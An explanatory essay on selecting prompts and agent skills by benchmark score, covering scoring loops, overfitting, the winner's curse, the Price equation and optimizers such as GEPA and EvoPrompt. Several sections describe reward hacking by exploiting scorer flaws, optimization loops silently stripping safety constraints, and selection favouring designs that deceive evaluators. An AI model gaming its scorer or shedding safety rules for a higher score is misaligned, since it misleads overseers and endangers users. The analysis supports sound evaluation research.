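# Choosing Prompts and Skills by Benchmark Score: What Else Gets Selected

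## How prompts and skills are scored, chosen and shipped

Choosing prompts by benchmark score is one way to improve an AI system without retraining it. A developer writes, generates or collects several versions of a prompt, the text that steers a language model, then runs each version on the same test tasks and ships the one with the highest score. Developers do the same with skills, which are saved instructions that an AI system loads for a particular kind of task. The tests usually cover how well the system does its job. But the winning text also affects how the system responds to harmful requests, how long its replies are and how often it makes up an answer, so choosing by score may change those traits even if the tests don't measure them.

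### How saved text steers a fixed model

A large language model (LLM) produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text in its input so far. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a developer who wants different behavior changes the input. Developers usually do this with a system message, or system prompt, which is a block of instructions that their software puts before whatever the user types. An example is "You answer questions about train tickets, in French, in under fifty words." Changing a single line can alter the replies to every user. *PromptCOS* (2025), a paper on tracing copied prompts, notes that companies typically conceal their system prompts, so most users never see them.

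Skills are written for agents, which are LLMs connected to tools so that they can search files, run code or send messages over many steps instead of only replying. Agent Skills, the documentation site for an open format that Anthropic developed, describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, with optional scripts and reference documents. At startup, the agent is given only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md and follows it, running the bundled scripts if the task calls for them. A skill can therefore have almost no effect on most conversations but largely determine what the agent does in a few. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF documents that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model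 opens only when it has a form to fill in.

A skill file needs a name and a description. The rest, as Hong points out in *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), is free text left to the author. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a survey by Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), defines a skill more formally as a package S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition that takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill is relevant and 0 if not. π is the procedure, T is the criterion for stopping, and R is the interface through which the skill combines with others. The definition has no separate component for what the agent must not do. A safety rule, if the author wrote one, will normally be in the text of π, and whoever rewrites that text can drop it.

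System messages and skills are both prompt artifacts, saved text that steers a model across many uses. Developers put both through much the same loop.

### The scoring loop

Suppose an online shoe shop wants an assistant to answer customers' messages. The developer writes one system message and asks an LLM for two variations on it, which gives a candidate pool of three. The assistant answers the same 40 old customer messages with each candidate, and a script checks every reply against the answer the shop's staff gave at the time.

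| Candidate | The line that sets it apart | Messages passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A | If the shop's policy does not cover a question, pass the customer to a colleague. | 31 |
| B | Settle every request in a single reply. | 35 |
| C | Restate the customer's problem before answering. | 33 |

The developer ships B, or asks the LLM for new variations on B and goes round again.

The 40 messages and their expected answers are a benchmark. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The script is the scorer, which assigns the score used for choosing. Other scorers include test suites for code and LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. B's lead over C may be luck. If B passes 87.5% of such messages in the long run, its score on a fresh set of 40 has a standard error of √(40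 × 0.875 × 0.125), or about two messages, which is the same size as its lead.

Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills* describes the loop for skills. An author starts with two or three test cases, each with a realistic request and a description of success, and runs each one with and without the skill, in a clean session each time. A script or an LLM marks the outputs against checkable statements, such as "The bar chart has labeled axes". The author then gives an LLM the failed checks, any human comments, the records of the runs and the current SKILL.md, asks for improvements, and repeats the tests. To compare two versions, the guide suggests showing both outputs to an LLM judge without revealing which version produced which. A tool described in Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* automates much of this and records the pass rate, time and token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes).

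*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) has a name for the with-and-without difference:

Skill Lift = score with the skill − score without it,

where the agent, model, task, workspace and grading policy all stay the same. Without that condition a strong model could make a useless skill look good. The gains can be large. On SkillsBench, a set of 86 hand-built tasks, skills written with care raised pass rates by 4.5 percentage points in software engineering and by 51.9 in healthcare, according to Ding and colleagues.

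LLMs often write the new candidates too, and *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) prints the instructions that two such methods use. The first asks for a number of diverse system prompts for a described task and doesn't use earlier results. The second shows the LLM earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and asks it to work out what makes the better ones better and then write some that should score higher still. In the second method, the scores affect which prompts are written as well as which are chosen. If the high-scoring prompts share a habit of phrasing, the LLM can copy it whether or not it raised their scores.

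Repeating the loop risks overfitting, where the text scores better on the items used for choosing but not on new ones. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* addresses this by splitting about 20 test queries 60/40. Failures in the larger part guide the rewriting, and scores on the smaller part, the validation set, decide which version wins, usually after about five rounds. The winner is then tested on five to ten fresh queries. These are a held-out set in the strict sense, because neither the person choosing nor any program has used them. People often use the term more loosely. *SkillOpt*, a method for improving skills automatically, calls its validation set "held-out" but uses it to choose every edit, accepting only those that strictly raise the validation score. Even a fresh set guards only against overfitting, because the same scorer grades it and will still miss whatever it missed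 before.

The choice of scorer also determines which prompt wins. *Textual User Taste* (2026) refined seven versions of a prompt that had LLMs write user profiles for a recommender system. LLM judges graded factuality, coherence and specificity. The longest prompt came first on factuality and coherence, and a shorter one came first on specificity, so the best prompt overall depended on the weight given to each criterion.

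### What the score leaves out

All 40 of the shoe shop's test messages came from ordinary customers, so none tested what the assistant does when a man asks for his former partner's delivery address. The right response is a refusal, meaning that the model declines to do what the user asks. B's extra line about settling every request in a single reply might make the assistant hand over the address where A would have passed the message to a colleague. It might equally make no difference, and B scores 35 either way. Readiness to refuse is an off-target trait here, meaning a property of the resulting behavior that the scorer does not measure. B's tone and its tendency to invent a policy where the shop has none are also off-target. Which traits are off-target depends on the scorer, so if the developer adds ten address requests to the test, refusal becomes part of the score.

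Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from April 2026, though it involved coding quality rather than safety. The company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. Nobody had chosen it for scoring higher than alternatives, so the problem was inadequate test coverage rather than selection.

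The Agent Skills guide warns skill authors that written checks "only check what you thought to write assertions for", and it asks for a human reviewer as well. Some newer scorers cover a wider range of qualities. *SkillAudit* (2026) builds tasks to fit each skill and measures safety and efficiency as well as usefulness, in an isolated environment. *SkillCT* (2026) rates public skills on nine dimensions of quality. A developer who ranks skills with such a tool may be selecting directly for whatever part of safety the tool tests.

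An evaluator may deliberately do the opposite, adjusting the prompt over successive runs to reduce refusals and find out the most a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, allows this. It is reasonable for a measurement, provided the evaluator documents each change, but it would be a strange way to write a prompt for customers.

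### Three routes from a top score to users

The highest-scoring prompts and skills reach users through prompt optimizers, developers who compare public ones, and leaderboards. These routes differ in who writes the candidates and who can see the lower-scoring ones.

A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, scores the versions and keeps the better ones; GEPA and MIPROv2 are well-known examples. Optimized prompts are often unreadable to humans, according to *PromptCOS*, but this matters little to the developer because users do not see them. Ding and colleagues call this process "skill evolution" when it is applied to skills, and sort the methods by what they learn from. Execution-feedback methods rewrite a skill after individual runs. One of them, Skills-Coach, writes several versions of a starting skill, runs them on synthetic cases and uses the highest-scoring version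 to improve the instructions. Trajectory distillation compares the records of many runs and extracts the steps worth reusing. Compression and augmentation merge duplicates, cut long files and fill gaps across whole skill libraries. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write or choose skills, rewarding it for success on the task.

In the same survey, Ding and colleagues warn that a loop that keeps rewriting skills without control may silently remove their safety constraints. They report no measurement of this risk, but they do explain why current tests would miss it. Of the six groups of skill benchmarks they review, only one covers safety and security, and its audits check a skill once, typically before installation. No benchmark in the survey, which covers work up to May 2026, follows a skill through successive rounds of feedback, and most record only pass or fail.

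A developer who picks a public prompt or skill is choosing among files that strangers wrote. Public sites offer a great many skills, and some publishers now attach scores. NVIDIA has released results for more than 300 of its own skills. It first ran static checks for problems such as hidden instructions and data theft, then tested two agent systems with and without each skill. Candidates that developers pass over stay public, so anyone can compare them with the favorites. But a developer who adopts a file also gets whatever else its author put in it.

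The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best, and they counted 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4. To test the effect of this selection, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference was noise, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Although these variants were models, not prompts, the same thing happens whenever someone picks the best of several noisy scores.

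Many prompts are shipped without being chosen by benchmark score. Among the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 34% ran on prompts written entirely by hand and another 45% on prompts that people drafted with an LLM's help, while 9% used prompt optimizers. In interviews, 15 of 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. A/B tests give different versions to different users, so they still select by a measured result, in this case users' behavior. The data date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution against reading them as fixed rates. Sen (2026), a co-author of the survey, presents an agent system in *KISS Sorcar* that can run GEPA from a single prompt, but says that its own system prompt was tuned by hand without an optimizer.

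### Selection pressure is a claim about cause

Which off-target traits become more common in shipped prompts and skills because developers choose by score? Selection pressure is the tendency of a choosing rule to make some traits more common among the things it keeps. The word "because" carries most of the difficulty. (The phrase has other uses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science applies it to evaluators who automate their grading and so drift toward measuring whatever a machine can score.)

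An odd trait in a shipped prompt does not prove selection pressure, because it could have arisen in other ways. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant, running on B, gives out a customer's address. The line about settling every request may have both raised the score and made the assistant more compliant, in which case choosing by score favored the fault. But the underlying model may give out addresses just as freely under A and C, in which case a prompt chosen at random would have had the same fault. Or someone may have added another instruction after the tests.

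Testing whether selection by score favored a trait requires measuring that trait in the losing candidates too and comparing the winner with the pool's average, which is what random picks would give on average. One pool is not enough, because with three candidates and no connection between score and compliance, the top scorer will still be the most compliant a third of the time. The comparison is harder for a prompt optimizer, since each round's candidates are derived from the previous round's winners. The fair control is a second run of the same program that keeps randomly chosen versions instead of the top scorers. Neither comparison is possible if a winning prompt is published without the rejected candidates.

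## Theory: why choosing by score also changes traits nobody scored

Choosing by score favors any trait that accompanies a high score. The trait may have suited the test items by luck or exploited a mistake in the scorer. It may also have helped on the test while causing trouble elsewhere, or just been in the same file as something useful.

### Four routes from the score to an unscored trait

The shoe shop's 40 test messages are a small sample, so some prompts will score well on them by chance. If many of the 40 happen to come from customers who want a one-line answer, a prompt that makes the assistant terse will win, even though it does no better on next month's messages. This overfitting still changes the assistant's manner, and a different 40 messages might have made it wordier instead.

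A flaw in the scorer does more lasting damage, because new messages don't remove it. Suppose the script passes any reply that contains the correct refund amount. A prompt that makes the assistant list every amount the shop could owe will score higher, even though it helps fewer people. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the intended task. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that keeps whichever prompt scores highest will keep this one.

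The score can also be accurate. Candidate B's line about settling every request in a single reply may really help ordinary customers but do harm when a stranger asks for an address. This is correlated change, in which an unscored trait shifts because it is associated with a high score.

Finally, a developer usually keeps or drops a prompt as a whole. If B's author had also told the assistant to recommend the shop's insurance, and none of the 40 messages touched on insurance, that instruction would ship along with the line that raised the score. This is hitchhiking, in which text that adds nothing to the score survives because it is in the same prompt or skill as text that does. A developer can detect a hitchhiking line by deleting it and rerunning the test, since the score won't change. Deleting B's line about single replies would remove the risk it creates but would also lower the score.

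### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists also have to separate change due to selection from change with other causes. A standard tool is an equation that the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Applied to a pool of prompts, the symbols mean the following.

- z is the trait of interest, measured for each candidate. Here it is the percentage of address requests that the assistant grants.
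- w is a candidate's fitness, the number of versions in the next round that derive from it. A rejected candidate has w = 0.
- Δz is the average trait among the versions derived from a candidate, minus the candidate's own.
- w̄ and z̄ are the pool's averages, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from this pool to the next.
- E is the average over all candidates in the pool. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, E(wz) − w̄z̄, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more descendants.

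Suppose A, B and C grant 10%, 40% and 10% of address requests, an average of 20%. The optimizer keeps only B and has an LLM write three new versions of it, which grant 45% on average, 5 points more than B. The values of w are 0, 3 and 0, so w̄ = 1. The covariance is (3 × 40)/3 − 1 × 20 = 20 points, and the last term is (3 × 5)/3 = 5 points. They add up to 25 points, the full rise from 20% to 45%.

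The covariance term is the change due to selection, and the other term is the change due to transmission, which is how the trait changes between a text and its rewritten versions. If the developer ships B unaltered, Δz is zero and selection accounts for all of the change.

Frank calls the equation a mathematical tautology, and *Price's equation made clear* stresses that it is an identity, not a prediction. It therefore can't show that choosing by score will favor compliance next time. In the example, the covariance is 20 points whether B's line caused both the high score and the compliance or the two occurred together by chance. A claim about selection pressure is justified only if the covariance keeps its sign over many pools.

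Frank also describes a refinement, which biologists know from the work of Lande and Arnold, that helps to tell the routes apart. Let y be a second trait, say how well the assistant solves ordinary problems, and fit fitness to both traits with w = β₁z + β₂y + residual. Then

Cov(w, z) = β₁ Var(z) + β₂ Cov(y, z),

where Var(z) is the variance of z, and β₁ and β₂ give the change in fitness that goes with each trait when the other stays fixed. In pure hitchhiking β₁ is zero. The trait spreads only because it happens to share files with y, and in an unrelated pool it may equally share files with bad instructions and disappear. Over many independent pools hitchhiking should therefore roughly cancel out, unless a habit of the authors ties the two together. Correlated change that comes from how the model responds to the winning text should recur in the same direction.

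### What the rewriting model adds without any selection

LLMs tend to make certain kinds of changes when they rewrite text. If a model adds 12 words to a prompt each time it revises it, the prompt will be 240 words longer after 20 rounds, even if length never affected a score. Someone who saw only the starting prompt and the winning prompt might conclude that longer prompts score better on the benchmark.

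In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In the first version, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they picked teachers at random but forgot some details and replaced them with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The average song became simpler along almost identical curves in all three versions, although selection favored simplicity only in the first, so a trend in a trait can be misleading about what was selected.

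Nettle argues that biologists can often ignore the transmission term because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to function. But people who pass on a song or a story change it in consistent directions, and an LLM that reads a prompt and writes a new one seems likely to do the same.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, provide direct evidence that an LLM's rewrites aren't neutral copies with a little random noise, though they studied programs instead of prompts. They had LLMs make 300 successive changes to short programs for steering an agent around a grid, and they accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited. The rate of these returns depended on the model and the wording of the request. The traditional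 method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, didn't converge in a comparable way. They looked only at the form of the programs and not at what they did, so the result doesn't tell us whether rewriting makes a prompt safer or less safe.

### One winner out of a hundred

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate prompts whose true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer tests each candidate on its own random set of 200 items. The standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.24 points, so sampling error adds more variation to the scores than real differences between the prompts do. The scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3.24²) = 3.81 points.

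The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 9.5 points above the pool's average. True quality accounts for 4/14.5, or 0.276, of the variance in scores, so the winner's true advantage is 0.276 times its lead, or 2.6 points. Breeders use the same calculation, R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the heritable share of the variance, and R is the gain in the offspring. The other 6.9 points are luck and will disappear when the developer tests the prompt on new items.

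Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces it to using the same data to choose the prompt and to estimate its performance. It can occur even if no model memorizes anything.

Suppose a trait that nobody scored, such as readiness to grant address requests, has a correlation of 0.4 with true quality. The winner's true quality is 2.6/2, or about 1.32, standard deviations above average, so the trait is on average 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.53 standard deviations above its own average. If the prompts grant 20% of address requests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will grant about 25%. The theory doesn't determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. If it were −0.4, the winner would grant about 15%, and choosing by score would have made the assistant safer.

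All candidates usually answer the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers every score together. This shared error does not affect which candidate wins, but the error specific to each candidate does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) builds its model on this distinction. How much error is shared depends on how similarly the candidates answer. The middle column below assumes that half of the error variance is shared, and the last column shows a test so long that no error remains.

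| Average for the winner, relative to the pool | Separate items | Same items, half the error shared | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in points | +9.5 | +7.6 | +5.0 |
| True quality, in points | +2.6 | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| Unscored trait, in standard deviations | +0.53 | +0.66 | +1.00 |

From left to right, the winner's score becomes more reliable and the unscored trait changes more. Adding test items is the usual way to reduce overfitting, but it increases correlated change, because the developer identifies high-quality candidates more accurately and so selects more strongly for any trait correlated with quality.

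Sharing items also has a drawback. If the 200 items happen to favor short answers, every candidate that produces short answers will score higher by chance. The errors are then no longer independent of answer length, and all developers who use that benchmark will be pushed toward shorter answers. Until somebody changed the items, this would look like a stable preference for brevity.

Prompt optimizers usually reuse their items for many rounds, which the formulas above don't cover. Hu and Tang tested Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. When the optimizer GEPA used 16 items to choose prompts for sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. Hu and Tang suggest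 that a lucky winner is hard to replace because later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Their data fit this effect, which they call lock-in, but don't isolate it as the cause. If lock-in occurs, the lucky winner's off-target traits also stay in place.

The same reported gain can be mostly real or mostly luck, depending on how many candidates were compared. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran two optimizers on a set of mathematics problems, and each reported a gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt made 20 comparisons on 50 items. In a simulation where no candidate was truly better, the best of 20 typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. SkillOpt's real gain on new problems was 0.4 points. GEPA compared only 3 candidates on 100 items, where luck typically yields 1.9 points and rarely more than 4.9. On new problems,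 it still gained 4.4 points on the study's combined score.

### Goodhart's law and flawed scorers

The trouble with scores is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting the highest score also selects for error, as with the 100 prompts. In the extremal form, strong selection reaches unusual cases where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. In the adversarial form, somebody or something deliberately manipulates the score.

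The remaining mechanism is the causal form, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scorer trained on human preferences may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting by that scorer then yields longer answers that are no better. A prompt that told the model to elaborate would score higher for the same reason.

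How much harm this does depends on how large the scorer's rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error (M = G + ξ). If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak, and the winner is still better than average, but by less than its score suggests. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the law is strong, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also cites work in which the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail.

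The example of 100 prompts used normal errors, so it is an example of the mild case. Suppose instead that one of the 100 triggers a bug in the scorer that adds 20 points. The best of the other 99 will score about 9.5 points above average, so the prompt that triggers the bug wins almost every time. If triggering the bug is unrelated to quality, choosing by score is now hardly better than picking a prompt at random.

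Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, with people deciding which designs receive computing resources. Each design's fitness is the sum of a part from real capability and a part from deceiving the evaluator. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable total, which requires both parts to reach their maximum. The same applies to prompts. If an LLM judge gives up to 80 points for solving the problem and up to 20 for sounding certain, only a prompt that does both can score 100.

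The proof needs strong assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every design must have at least a fixed chance of leaving a copy that reproduces itself unchanged forever. An optimizer that never discards its best version comes close to the second condition. Capability and deception must also vary independently, so that more of one never requires less of the other. If sounding certain made the assistant solve fewer problems, the version with the highest total might do little of it. Harris suggests that replacing human judgment with objective tests could remove the selection for deceiving people, though it would still leave room for reward hacking.

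### Wahi's comparison of weights, selection and text

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) compares reward hacking across three ways of improving a language model system: training the model's weights, selecting the best of several outputs from a fixed model, and revising a lasting text such as a prompt. "Selection" here means choosing among answers to the same question. Choosing among prompts or skills falls under revising text, because it changes the text that the model works from.

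Wahi defines the gap g as the average score minus the average true value, so g is how much the scorer overrates the system on average. Scorer error here includes requirements the scorer omits as well as ones it misjudges. If the assistant's job includes refusing requests for addresses, a test without such requests has an error, and the harm from B's line counts as scorer error too.

The paper gives a limit on how much the gap can grow:

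|g(new) − g(old)| ≤ M √(d/2)

M is the width of the range of possible scorer errors on a single output. The distance d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs, which measures how far the probabilities of the system's outputs have moved. It is zero if nothing has changed. If scores and true values both run from 0 to 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2. If d is 0.02, √(d/2) is 0.1, so the scorer's overrating can have grown by at most 0.2.

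To use this limit, a developer has to measure behavior rather than count edited words, because a one-line instruction can change the outputs greatly while a long addition can change almost nothing. Measuring d may be impossible for a model that another company hosts. The limit only caps how much worse the scorer's error can get, so task performance may still fall.

A prompt that changes behavior a lot can be harder to exploit than one that changes it slightly. Wahi shows this with an example of three possible outputs, each with a starting probability of 1/3. All three are worthless, but the scorer gives the second one full marks. One change moves the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280. This reduces the gap between score and true value from 0.33 to 0.15, because the second output becomes less likely. Another change moves them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a distance of only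 0.013, but raises the gap to 0.40 because the second output becomes more likely.

A longer illustration uses five outputs and two faulty scorers.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

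Scorer A overrates the rare outputs d and e. Scorer B overrates a, the most common output. The average true value starts at 0.31. Wahi then applies three methods. The stand-in for training can redistribute probability freely among the five outputs. Selection draws up to 4,096 outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The stand-in for a prompt can only shift probability along one fixed direction, toward e or back toward a, up to a limit.

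Under scorer A, selection first raises the true value to 0.68, because it finds c. With more draws it finds e nearly every time, and the true value falls toward 0.10. With free redistribution, the true value peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40. With the prompt-like method, it ends at 0.60, because the method's limits keep it from concentrating on e.

With scorer B, the result for the prompt-like method is reversed. The method shifts probability toward a, which was already common, and the true value falls from 0.31 to 0.04 while the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87. A limit on how far a prompt can change behavior gives little protection if the scorer mistakenly rewards behavior close to what the model already does.

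These figures are all calculations from the table. Wahi reports no new language-model experiments, and chose the prompt-like method as an illustration without claiming that real prompts work that way. The illustration proves that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. The paper's evidence from real systems comes from earlier work, including Wahi's own production cases.

### Keeping candidates at random

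Frank gives a second version of the Price equation, which shows why a control run with randomly kept candidates can separate selection from the rewriting model's habits:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

Here z′ is the average trait among the versions derived from a candidate. The last term no longer contains w. It is the average change that the rewriting model makes, or would make, to the candidates in the pool, whether or not the optimizer keeps them.

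Running one round twice, from the same pool and with the same rewriting model, can isolate the effect of choosing by score. The optimizer keeps the top scorers in one run and the same number of prompts at random in the other. Random choice has no systematic connection with any trait, so over many repetitions the covariance averages zero and only E(Δz) remains. Subtracting the random run's average change from the scored run's change leaves Cov(w, z′)/w̄, the effect of selection. If the LLM adds 5 points of compliance to any prompt it rewrites, the shoe shop's compliance rises from 20% to 25% on average in the random run and from 20% to 45% in the scored run, so selection accounts for the 20-point difference.

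Over several rounds, the texts in the two runs grow more different, so the subtraction no longer isolates one covariance. The difference is still the total effect of the rule for keeping candidates, including its influence on which texts the LLM rewrites next. That influence could matter if, for example, the LLM makes drastic repairs to poor prompts and light edits to good ones, because a scored run would rarely give it a poor prompt to repair.

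When an optimizer also shows the rewriting model the scores or the failed test cases, their influence is part of the transmission term in the Price equation. If the model gets this feedback in both runs, comparing them can show no effect of selection even though the benchmark changed the trait. An experimenter can check for this by adding a run in which the rewriting model gets no scores or feedback.

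The test also needs many pools. In the example of 100 prompts with separate items, the winner's trait was 0.53 standard deviations above the pool's average, but a single winner varies around that figure by almost a full standard deviation. Even if the trait were measured perfectly, an experimenter would need about 27 pools for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. Comparing each winner with one candidate kept at random, rather than with the pool's average, would take about 55 pools.

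If the winners differ from the random picks, further runs can help identify the cause. If the difference disappears when the experimenter chooses by scores on fresh items from the same source, it came from chance fit to the original items. If it persists on fresh items but disappears under a more accurate scorer of the same task, the old scorer's flaw is the likely cause. A difference due to correlated change should persist under both the fresh items and the better scorer, and deleting lines one at a time will show whether the text responsible for the trait also raised the score.

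## What the prompt-search papers show about winning prompts

Papers on prompt optimizers are the largest public record of which texts win on a benchmark. They usually print the starting prompt, the winning prompt and both scores, but not the rejected candidates. So they can show what winning prompts look like, and sometimes which part of a prompt raised its score, but can rarely demonstrate selection pressure.

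### Early winners

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), from 2022, is the simplest of the well-known methods. An LLM reads example inputs and outputs and writes many instructions that could have produced those outputs. The program then scores each instruction and keeps the best. Its most famous winning prompt extends "Let's think step by step", a phrase researchers had already found by hand. APE's version tells the model to work the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". It raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K, a harder set of school math problems.

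OPRO (Optimization by Prompting, 2023) also shows the LLM how earlier prompts scored. *CRCL at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a competition entry that used OPRO, shows the LLM some labeled examples as well. The LLM's new instruction joins the list of earlier instructions if it scores higher than the worst one on the list. The program does this ten times.

OPRO's best-known winning prompt is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 80.2% on GSM8K with it, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". The software company Morph reports in its guide *Prompt Optimization* (2026) that OPRO's instructions beat the older phrase by more than 5% on 19 of the 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

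Other results from the same experiments suggest caution about crediting the deep breath. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines it with the 71.8% prompt, scored 49.4%, lower than either. The effect of a phrase depends on the words around it, so the only way to find out what the deep breath contributed is to delete it from that exact prompt and rerun the test.

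RLPrompt, from 2022, uses reinforcement learning to choose a prompt's tokens one at a time, and the winning prompts are often ungrammatical strings that no person would write. In 2024, Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi had models optimize their own instructions for GSM8K. Llama 2 70B's best prompt on a set of 50 questions was written like a scene from Star Trek, with the model addressed as "Command" and asked to plot a course through turbulence. The optimizer scored whole prompts, so we can't tell from its result whether the Star Trek framing helped.

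These phrases may not matter much to current models. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, point out that most studies of black-box optimization used small models or older ones such as GPT-3.5.

### One round of evolutionary search

EvoPrompt (2023) searches for prompts using a procedure modeled on biological evolution, with an LLM producing the variants. One version uses a genetic algorithm. According to *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), EvoPrompt's prompts scored higher than human-written ones on several benchmarks.

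1. **Population.** The program starts with a fixed number of prompts, some written by people and some by an LLM, and scores each one on a development set.
2. **Parents.** It draws two prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores.
3. **Crossover.** It asks an LLM to combine the two parents into one prompt.
4. **Mutation.** It asks the LLM to alter the combined prompt.
5. **Survival.** After producing a batch of children in this way, it scores them, puts them together with the old population and keeps the best. Then it starts the next round.

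The shoe shop's prompts A, B and C passed 31, 35 and 33 messages, so they would have a 31%, 35% and 33% chance of being the first parent. The choice of parents barely favors B. Nearly all the selection happens in the last step, where the program discards the low scorers.

Suppose the program draws B ("Settle every request in a single reply") and C ("Restate the customer's problem before answering"). Crossover might give "Restate the customer's problem, then settle it in the same reply". Mutation might turn this into "Sum up the problem in one line and resolve it without asking anything further". Neither parent contained an instruction not to ask questions. The rewriting model added it, and if the child scores well, the program will keep that instruction along with the rest of the prompt.

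Crossover in biology can separate a useful gene from a useless one next to it, but an LLM that merges two prompts may keep the useless lines from both.

Promptbreeder, also from 2023, evolves both the prompts and the instructions that tell the LLM how to mutate them, which is why *Goldsmith* (2026) calls its search "self-referential". An instruction that leads to high-scoring prompts survives along with them, so selection also acts on the rewriting model's habits.

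### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced GEPA, which replaces blind mutation with a written diagnosis of what went wrong. GEPA starts from one simple prompt and divides its training items into two sets, one for feedback and one for comparing candidates. Each iteration has five steps.

1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidates.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of feedback items. It saves the full record of each run, the score and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message or a list of failed checks.
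3. An LLM reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions caused the failures and writes a new version. If the system uses several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it unless it scores higher than its parent.
5. A version that passes joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on every item in the comparison set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the comparison set.

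The test in step 4 takes little compute but is weak. The GEPA runs in *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) used batches of three items. If parent and child are equally good and each has an independent 0.7 probability of passing any item, the child will still beat its parent about 33% of the time and enter the pool, even though the rewrite improved nothing.

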